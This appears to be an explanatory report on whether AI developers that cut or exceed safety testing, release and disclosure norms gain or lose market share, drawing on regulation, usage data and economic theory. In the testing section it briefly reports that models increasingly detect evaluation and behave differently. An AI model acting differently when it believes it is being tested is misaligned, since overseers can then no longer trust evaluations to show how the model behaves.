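# Do AI developers that depart from safety and release norms gain or lose market share?

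## What are the safety and release norms, and what counts as departing from them?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, most of them test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and publish some account of the results. Some also let outsiders examine the model or open it to a small group of users first. These practices are norms, meaning that most frontier developers follow them and expect the others to do so, whether or not a law requires it. They take time and money, and a company can do more or less than its peers. Industry observers disagree about how that choice affects its market share.

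On the *All-In* podcast in June 2024, David Sacks, a technology investor who later became an adviser to President Trump, predicted a "Darwinian" race to build AI that matches human ability across the board. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that logs forecasts from the show, quotes him as saying that "the companies that care about safety more than others are going to lose". The argument for this view is that a company that tests for longer releases its product later and loses customers to companies that have already released theirs.

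The opposite prediction is that safety attracts buyers, because they prefer a supplier they can trust, and that rivals must then match that supplier's safety. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Some official documents contain similar arguments. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. California's legislature declared in 2025 that transparency about AI can help competition as well as public trust. Neither document includes sales figures to support the point.

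In November 2025 All-In Predictions marked the Sacks forecast as undecided, partly because there was no agreed ranking of which companies care most about safety. That is a fair complaint, because outsiders cannot observe how much a company cares. They can often find out whether it ran a test, when it released a model to the public and what it published, so any answer has to start from those acts.

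### Five practices and what they cost

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders know the kinds of cost far better than their size.

Tests for dangerous abilities take two main forms. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or programming problems. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful results out of the model. Both need skilled staff and can delay a launch. They are also getting harder to do well because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Safeguards added after testing can cost a developer more than the tests. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Filters that screen requests and answers use additional computing power,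 and stricter safeguards can make a model less useful to honest customers.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does if it finds them. Most rely on if-then commitments, such as tightening security and restricting access if a model could give a novice real help with a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at its highest risk level until safeguards are adequate. Meta's rules out releasing a model that reaches its second-highest risk level. A framework places little burden on a developer until a model crosses one of these thresholds. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare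 our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer has to finish it by launch day, and critics and competitors can use the weaknesses it lists.

In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer, such as staff at a government institute or a specialist firm, examine the model. The developer must give them access to an unreleased product and fit its schedule around theirs. Granting them little time or access is easier for the developer, but makes them likely to miss faults.

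In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group, then widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. This reduces sales more directly than any other practice on the list, because every customer outside the first group must wait or buy elsewhere.

### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first, citing the danger that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was an experiment, and no competitor had agreed to do the same.

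Shared expectations came later, with government prompting. At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. But by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

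In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, that named thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised internal and external red-teaming and public reports on what their models can and cannot do. But their risk assessments had to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the commitments set no minimum period of testing before a launch.

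Even so, writing frameworks became more common. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies had made a separate set of safety pledges in December 2024. When California legislated in September 2025, its lawmakers stated in the act that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

### Which practices are now legal duties

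That act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A system card containing this information is enough under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which prescribes no particular test or waiting period. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the state trusts companies to design their own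 risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three states differ on outside scrutiny. Drafts in California and New York would have required developers to hire independent evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois kept a requirement for outside scrutiny, which KPMG describes as a yearly independent audit of compliance. Such an audit is narrower than a fresh test of the model, since a company can comply faithfully with a weak framework. In September 2026, California adopted two laws that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring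 independent audits, assessments*.

The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, broadly those trained with at least 10^25 operations. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

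Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a developer with €20 billion in yearly sales, 3% is €600 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of which concerned independent evaluation (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

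In the United States, testing before release remains voluntary at the federal level. An executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme in which developers may give the government early access to their models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, so early government testing is now a norm among the large American developers.

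| Practice | Legal duty in late 2026 | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The EU requires evaluation of the most capable models; California requires a developer to follow the testing rules in its own framework | Which tests to run and how deeply; in California, also what result should block a release |
| Safety framework | California requires large developers to publish one and comply with it; the EU code asks the same of signatories | Where most of the thresholds lie |
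| System card | California requires a public risk summary by release day | How much detail to give beyond a summary |
| Outside testing | Illinois requires yearly compliance audits; the EU code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | In California, whether to use outsiders at all, though it must disclose how far they took part |
| Staged release | None under SB 53 or the AI Act's duties for top models | Everything |

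The law has gone furthest on disclosure. It says least about timing, where the conflict with sales is sharpest.

### Three kinds of departure, in two directions

A developer can depart from the norms on testing, release timing or disclosure by doing either less or more than most of its peers. Timing includes who gets a model as well as when, because a restricted release delays access for everyone left out. Two of the examples below are hypothetical and are marked as such.

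| | Below the norm | Above the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A developer ships a new model without any test for help with weapons or hacking (hypothetical) | One developer of the four at Bletchley had given Britain's institute early access by April 2024, when the other three reportedly had not |
| Timing | A developer opens a model with exceptional hacking skills to everyone on the first day (hypothetical) | Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software flaws, in April 2026 |
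| Disclosure | Google launched a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode in February 2026 and pointed to risk evaluations of an earlier model | NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, a risk that most frameworks leave out |

The Google case shows why the kinds of departure need to be separated. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Google had run additional safety evaluations on the new version. If so, Google disclosed less than its peers would have but did not necessarily test less, and customers could not have known whether it had.

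This report measures departures against what peers do, which falls well short of what they pledged. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also cites a scorecard on the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. By the strict definition, then, the norm is to do some testing and publish some report, and thorough testing for these dangers is not yet a norm. A company that tests thoroughly does more than its peers, although sixteen companies pledged to do the same.

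### Breaking a promise and breaking a norm

A developer can therefore break its own commitment without departing from the norm. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 is a disputed example. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics read its framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that can also act on their own over long periods. Gallagher sides with the critics. Either way, the rule was OpenAI's own, and because frameworks set different thresholds, a rival with the same model might not have committed to those safeguards.

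A company can also depart from its competitors' practice without breaking a promise. Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, when most of its large competitors were signing, though it had never promised to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The refusal does not show that Meta tests less than the companies that signed. Other cases involve both a broken promise and a departure from common practice. For example, xAI, the maker of Grok, published its full safety framework six months after the deadline that it and the other signatories had accepted in Seoul.

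Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is harder to classify. The company dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher argues that the commitment failed because it bound Anthropic alone. That is not quite right on paper, since OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks also contain clauses on halting development, and the Seoul text includes a promise not to develop or deploy in the extreme case. But the Seoul text also lets signatories revise their approach if they publish their reasons. The change is best described as Anthropic withdrawing a promise of its own. Whether it also fell below its peers' standards depends on whether they would ever act on their halting clauses, which nobody outside those companies knows.

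Under California's SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own published framework, but not if it merely promises less than its competitors. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it and kept its fuller policy voluntary.

Shortening safety tests and breaking a promise can affect market share differently. Shorter testing can bring a product to market sooner. A broken promise may save no time, but it can make buyers doubt the company's word on matters they care about more, such as how it handles their data. If customers leave after a broken promise, they may be reacting to the dishonesty, so their departure is poor evidence that they would have paid for the tests.

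## How can one tell whether a safety decision changed market share?

The first step is to establish that a developer's market share changed, which is hard because no public figure covers the whole AI market. Analysts count users, visits, paying businesses or money, and a developer can lead on one measure while trailing on another. Even when share clearly changes, a safety decision is only one of several possible causes.

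### What each measure counts and misses

The most familiar figures count the people who open an assistant's phone app at least once in a month or a day. In a monthly count, someone who tries an app once counts the same as someone who works in it every day. App counts also leave out people who use the assistant in a browser, which is a large omission for Anthropic's Claude. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the Claude app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). Business Standard reported that the firm's estimate for May was 245 million when browser users were included. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) calls this wider count "True Audience".

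Similarweb, another analytics firm, estimates visits to each assistant's website. A visit lasts until the person has been inactive for 30 minutes, so a quick question and an afternoon of steady work each count once. The figures leave out phone apps, coding tools and assistants inside other products. Graphite, a marketing agency, estimated in *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* that mobile apps account for 83% of worldwide use. Microsoft's Copilot is especially undercounted because people use it within Windows and Office, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Visit counts also miss the growing amount of work people do per session, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

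The best-known figures on business customers come from Ramp, an American company that handles card and invoice payments. Each month it checks which AI firms its customers paid. In October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to its economist Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. These are adoption rates, so a business that pays both firms counts toward both, and one that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million. Ramp acknowledges that it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and that its customers are more likely than other businesses to adopt AI. It probably undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini as part of Google's Workspace office software, as Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) explains.

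Companies also pay to connect their own software to a model through a programming interface. Developers usually bill for this by the token, a short piece of text, so spending depends on price as well as use. In July 2026, Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic but 11.4% of the dollars they spent, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, whose sample leans towards technology firms. Kharazian found that the average price of a token fell by 21% in one month that autumn. A developer that cuts its prices can process more text for more customers and still lose share of spending.

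Revenue covers everything customers pay for, but OpenAI and Anthropic calculate it differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the whole dollar and OpenAI counts only its 20-cent cut. A source quoted in Albergotti's *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (2026) said that counting the full amount would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue. That is more than the $6 billion gap between the two companies at about that time, when The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* put annualized revenue at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic.

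A few large contracts can also move revenue share. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Consumer apps contribute much less, with subscriptions bringing in $789 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Even among phone apps, one with fewer users can earn more. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), an academic analysis of app-store data up to December 2025, reports that Claude had about one twenty-fifth as many users as Gemini but 61% more mobile revenue.

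### Three answers for the same quarter

Measures of market share can diverge widely, as they did in the third quarter of 2026. Graphite combined Similarweb's estimates of website visits and mobile app sessions for six assistants, as reported in the Russian news article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*. Sensor Tower counted app users. Similarweb's browser figures for September differ from both.

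| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits plus app sessions, third quarter (Graphite) | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |
| App users, third quarter (Sensor Tower) | more than 60% | about 26% | about 4% |
| Browser visits only, September (Similarweb) | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

Gemini has more than six times as many app users as Claude by Sensor Tower's count, yet Claude is ahead by Graphite's. Both can be right, because Sensor Tower counts people and Graphite counts visits. For example, if 60 people each open one assistant 40 times a month and 26 people each open another six times, the first has 70% of the users and 94% of the visits.

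Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026*, a Sensor Tower blog post, that ChatGPT's users spent about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude's users and 100 for Gemini's. Multiplying those minutes by each assistant's share of app users gives ChatGPT roughly 81% of the time people spent on the three assistants, which is very close to Graphite's figure.

The same calculation gives Gemini about 16%, so time spent does not explain its 5% share in Graphite's count. The six assistants had 76 billion sessions in September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, and 5% of that is 3.8 billion. About 2.6 billion of those were browser visits to Gemini, which leaves about 1.2 billion app sessions. That is little more than one a month for each of the billion app users that Google announced in August, according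 to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*. Perhaps many of those people hardly use Gemini. Similarweb may also miss some uses, such as when someone opens Gemini by holding down a button on an Android phone. Graphite said in its earlier analysis that it could not check the app data independently.

Two figures with the same name can also differ widely. The marketing company BrightEdge put ChatGPT's share of the visits that AI assistants send to other websites at 95.1% in August, while Graphite had put it at 60% in July. Anyone who writes that Claude has passed Gemini, or that ChatGPT has lost share, therefore needs to name one measure and use it throughout. Switching from Graphite's count to Similarweb's browser count between two dates would lower ChatGPT's apparent share by 25 points even if customers' behavior had not changed.

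### How a firm can lose share and gain users

On Sensor Tower's wider count, ChatGPT grew from 1.05 billion monthly users in December 2025 to 1.11 billion in May 2026, but its share fell from 52.8% to 46.4%. These figures imply that the market total grew by 20%, from about 2 billion to 2.4 billion, while ChatGPT grew by 6%. In Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), Maayan Zohar Basteker describes the same effect in web traffic, where a leader whose traffic stays flat in a growing market can appear to be declining.

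An assistant's share can also fall because some people use several assistants. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT, and 25 of them install Claude without giving ChatGPT up. Analysts count those 25 people twice, for a total of 125 users, so ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 80% even though it has lost no users. Sensor Tower's total of 2.4 billion appears to include such double counting, since it is roughly the sum of the assistants' separate audiences.

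Businesses are far more likely than consumers to use several AI suppliers at once. About 20% of chatbot users used at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia in Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026). In May 2026, Ramp found that 52% of its customers that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both. Most firms that try cheaper models also keep the expensive ones. Of the businesses that used platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models, 93.2% also used Anthropic, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

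People who download a new assistant use their old one somewhat less. Sensor Tower found that Americans who downloaded Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT about 5% less in the following month. Apptopia estimated a 13.5% fall in time spent, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. Neither figure looks like a mass departure, and neither proves that Claude caused the fall, since people already tiring of ChatGPT may have been the most likely to download a rival.

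### Gemini, Android and other rival explanations

Developers usually release new models, change prices or buy advertising in the same months as they make a safety decision. According to Huang, OpenAI spent over 800% more on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Anthropic spent 1,184% more. Claude's surge that spring followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but it also followed a Super Bowl campaign and the arrival of advertisements in ChatGPT.

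Gemini's growth is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. Its share of browser visits roughly doubled between October 2025 and September 2026, a period that includes the February launch of Deep Think, when Google disclosed less than its peers. Monthly browser visits to Gemini rose from 1.1 billion in October to 2 billion in January, and reached 2.6 billion in September. About 60% of the increase in visits therefore came before the launch, and it coincided with the release of a new model, Gemini 3, in late 2025. The doubling in share is therefore weak evidence that disclosing less did Google no harm, or that it helped.

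Google also builds Gemini into Search, Gmail and Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, which gives it a way to reach people that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. In mid-2025 nearly 90% of Gemini's mobile users were on Android, compared with 60% of ChatGPT's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini still lags behind ChatGPT on the web*. By 2026 Sensor Tower put the figures at 81% and 70%. Many of Gemini's Android users may have started using it because it was already on their phone, regardless of what Google had tested or published.

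Preinstallation on Android explains only part of Gemini's growth. Its monthly users on iPhones and iPads, where Google lacks that advantage, rose by more than 800% in a year, Sensor Tower's Seema Shah told Business Standard. The starting point was low, but these people had to choose to install the app. Comparing Apple and Android users helps separate the effect of preinstallation from other causes, but it cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of a safety decision, because both reach Apple and Android users alike.

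Market share sometimes changes without customers making a choice. Gemini's count of paying subscribers grew when Google moved existing paid users onto its AI plan, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*.

### What a convincing test needs

An event study estimates an event's effect by comparing an outcome just before and after the event with what one would have expected without it. The right date to study depends on how the decision might affect market share. If a developer skips a test so that it can release a model early, in March, and a newspaper reveals this in June, the early release could win customers from March, but buyers cannot punish the developer for skipping the test until June.

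An analyst needs market share figures for the months before the decision, to see whether share was already rising or falling. A comparison group unaffected by the decision shows how prices, advertising and new rivals would have changed share anyway. The figures must continue for months afterwards, because customers who leave may come back.

In an invented case, a developer sells the same assistant in two similar countries, Northland and Southland. At the end of February it releases a new model in Southland but holds it back in Northland for three months of extra safety tests. The table shows the developer's share of monthly users in each country.

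| | November | February | May | Following November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (release delayed) | 32% | 30% | 25% | 24% |
| Southland (released on time) | 42% | 40% | 38% | 34% |
| Northland's change since February | | | −5 points | −6 points |
| Southland's change since February | | | −2 points | −6 points |
| Estimated effect of the delay | | | −3 points | 0 |

The delay reduced the developer's share in Northland by three points by May. Its share fell five points there and two points in Southland, where there was no delay, and it had been falling two points a quarter in both countries before the delay. By the following November, the loss from the delay had gone, since share had fallen six points in both countries. If the developer's Northland share had been 21% instead, the three-point loss would have looked permanent, and rivals would have kept the customers they won by being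 first.

The estimate is reliable only if the two countries are otherwise similar. If a rival ran a large campaign in Northland alone that spring, the campaign could account for the three points. A developer that launches everywhere on the same day leaves no country like Southland as a baseline, so analysts often compare it with its rivals instead, which is riskier. When customers worth three points of share move to a rival, the developer falls by three points and the rival rises by three, so the comparison suggests an effect of six. If the event instead makes people wary of AI in general, the rival loses customers too, and the comparison understates the damage.

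Small effects are also hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, the share of Ramp's customers that paid OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points in September 2026 and did not change in October. A one-point change in the month after a safety decision would therefore be weak evidence that the decision caused it, unless similar changes followed several similar decisions.

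## What makes safety different from other things buyers pay for?

A company that sells slow software loses customers because the people who choose the supplier notice the slowness and suffer from it. Much of what frontier developers do for safety is different, because customers often cannot see it or gain little from it themselves. Testing more or less than its peers may therefore not change a developer's sales.

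### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge clothes before paying and wine after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the garage replaced a part that still worked.

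Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. It can mean a good whose buyers don't know what they need, such as a repair for a driver who does not know what is wrong with the car. It can also mean a good whose buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. For example, a shopper who wants tuna caught without harming dolphins cannot tell from the tin whether the fishing company complied. AI safety mostly fits the second meaning. If one developer tests a model for three months and another tests a similar model for a week, their customers may get the same answers to the same questions, and so be unable to tell which model was tested longer.

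However, customers can easily see some of the drawbacks of safety measures. If one assistant refuses a harmless question, the user can ask a rival within a minute. A developer that adds safeguards can therefore lose customers over refusals without gaining any for preventing harm that customers never hear about. Some safety work does improve the product in ways customers notice, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones.

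Competition may not correct the problem. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade in artificial markets for a credence good, and varied the rules. When sellers had no duty to provide adequate quality, competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still frequently provided inadequate quality. Imposing that duty made a large difference, but letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little. In earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran on goods that buyers can judge after use, reputation and competition both helped.

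The experiment may understate what reputation can do in AI. Its buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, but AI customers can read about other people's bad experiences. The experiment also modelled the driver's problem, and a driver at least learns whether the car runs.

### How little a clean record tells a buyer

A customer could try to judge a model's safety by using it for a while and seeing whether anything goes wrong. This works for common faults but not rare ones. Suppose a model causes serious harm either once in 10,000 uses or once in 100,000, and the customer initially considers both rates equally likely. If the chance of harm in each use is *p* and uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows what the customer can conclude if no harm occurs.

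| Uses without harm | Chance of this record at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of this record at a risk of 1 in 100,000 | Customer's confidence that the model is the safer kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 71% |
| 33,000 | 3.7% | 71.9% | 95% |

After 1,000 uses without harm, a customer has learned almost nothing about the risk. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 33,000 uses, or four and a half years at 20 uses a day, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Large customers can learn about risks that individuals cannot. A company with 5,000 employees who each use the model 20 times a day could reach that confidence within a working day, provided they recognise and report harm.

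A single failure is also weak evidence about which model is safer. Even the safer model has a 28% chance of causing harm at least once in 33,000 uses, so a customer who leaves at the first incident will sometimes leave the better supplier. News reports can also mislead readers who count incidents without allowing for how much each model is used. A model that handles a billion requests a day with a failure risk of 1 in 100,000 fails 10,000 times a day. A rival with ten times the risk but only 20 million requests a day fails 2,000 times, and may look safer.

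Buyers can learn almost nothing from experience about which developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe. If one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance, an observer who starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be the safer one would need about 3,300 disaster-free years from one of them to be 95% confident that it is safer.

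### Harm to people who are not customers

Even a buyer who knew the risks exactly might ignore those that fall on others. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers, such as a water heater bursting in the buyer's home, from those that hurt strangers, such as a petrol tanker exploding beside a road. Customers pay less for a heater they think is dangerous, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without a lawsuit. But they have no self-interested reason to avoid petrol delivered by a dangerous tanker.

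One of Shavell's examples, stated here in dollars, shows the effect on competition. A product costs $10 to make and causes $9 of expected harm per unit. Spending $2 more on care reduces the expected harm to $3. Shavell's example concerns harm to strangers, but the same arithmetic works for harm to customers. The table assumes that competition keeps each firm's price equal to its costs, and the totals include any harm that the buyer knowingly accepts.

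| Who bears the harm | Careless firm | Careful firm | Which firm attracts buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who know the risk | $10 + $9 = $19 | $12 + $3 = $15 | Careful |
| Customers who do not know the risk | $10 | $12 | Careless |
| Strangers, and the firm pays nothing | $10 | $12 | Careless |
| Strangers, and the firm pays for all harm | $10 + $9 = $19 | $12 + $3 = $15 | Careful |

In every row, $2 spent on care prevents $6 of harm, so society gains when firms take care. But the careful firm wins customers only when those customers bear the harm and know about it, or when the law makes firms pay for the harm they cause.

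Many AI harms fall on people who didn't buy the product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people using AI to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The customer who made the images may be satisfied with the product. Bengio and colleagues also note that victims often cannot trace an AI-related harm to a particular design choice, which makes it harder to hold the developer liable.

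Some customers are also potential victims. A bank that buys an AI model could lose money if criminals used the same model to attack it. But the bank cannot protect itself by switching suppliers, because the criminals can keep using the model. Its choice of supplier barely changes the risk, so even a well-informed, purely self-interested bank would choose on price and performance.

Some buyers pay to spare others harm, as demand for dolphin-friendly tuna shows. A company that builds a model into its product may also bear part of its users' losses through complaints and lawsuits.

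### Losses too large to pay

Lawsuits make a firm pay for harm to strangers only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that cannot pay the full damages a court awards. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident costs others $30,000 or $100,000, and so treats the two accidents alike. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

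The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer on a larger scale. Suppose one has $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million in expected damage a year but save the developer only $25 million. A rival that skips the safeguard would be $175 million a year better off on average, which it could spend on lower prices or more computing power.

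Insurance does not easily close the gap. A person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so going uninsured can be cheaper. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care. A firm that takes adequate care then owes nothing, which is a stronger incentive than a slightly lower chance of having to pay. But a court must decide what counts as adequate care, and that standard is unsettled for AI.

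Customers' power to punish a developer has a similar limit. The most they can do is all leave, so a developer that would be ruined by one disaster would lose no more from a disaster ten times as large.

### When the whole industry takes the blame

Customers who learn of a failure may not know how much to blame the developer responsible. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1993) models groups in which outsiders see only part of each member's past conduct. Outsiders therefore judge a member partly by its own record and partly by what others in the group have done. The group's reputation would not matter if they knew each member's record perfectly, and no member would gain by behaving well if they knew nothing about individuals.

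Tirole's examples are corrupt societies and workers inside a firm, but extending his model to competing AI companies seems reasonable, because few customers can tell whether a fault in one developer's AI is also present in its rivals'. The effect of a failure on market share depends on whom people blame. Suppose five developers have 100 million users each and one has a serious failure. If 50 million of its users blame that developer and move to its rivals, its share falls from 20% to 10%. If people instead come to distrust AI in general and each developer loses 10 million users, each still has a 20% share.

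In the second case, the developer that failed bears only a fifth of the lost business, the same share as a careful rival, so it has less reason to prevent the failure. To see how often customers spread blame this way, we can look at the record of other industries.

Tirole's model also suggests that distrust can last. A single burst of corruption can leave a society corrupt for good, because newcomers are distrusted for what others did before them and so have too little to gain from being honest. Likewise, an AI developer that entered the market after a scandal might earn little trust from extra testing.

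### Why silence should count as bad news

Publishing test results seems to avoid these problems, at least for risks that buyers care about, and it might work even without a law. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why sellers with good news should reveal it and why other sellers should then have to follow. The economist Paul Milgrom made the same argument that year.

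Suppose five developers have taken the same safety test and scored 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Buyers know these five scores but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each developer scored the average, 60, so the developer with 100 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 50 for the four that remain silent, so the developer with 80 publishes too. That lowers the assumed average to 40, and the developer with 60 publishes. Buyers now assume an average of 30 for the last two, so the one with 40 publishes, and buyers can work out that the developer still silent scored 20.

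If this reasoning held for AI, a developer that disclosed less than its peers would lose customers immediately, because buyers would assume the worst. The reasoning requires results that buyers can believe and compare, but AI developers largely choose their own tests and write their own system cards. It also requires that publishing do developers little harm. If publishing hurt each developer by the equivalent of 15 points, the one with 40 would stay silent, because it would gain only 10 by publishing. Developers can also have legitimate reasons not to publish, such as protecting a trade secret, which makes silence harder to interpret.

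Buyers must also notice silence and distrust it, and experiments suggest that many do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to reveal information to others, who then had to act on what they had or had not heard. Participants tended to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information, which matches the theory. But many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence, so withholding bad news was a sensible strategy. Those who withheld information predicted the recipients' reactions accurately on average.

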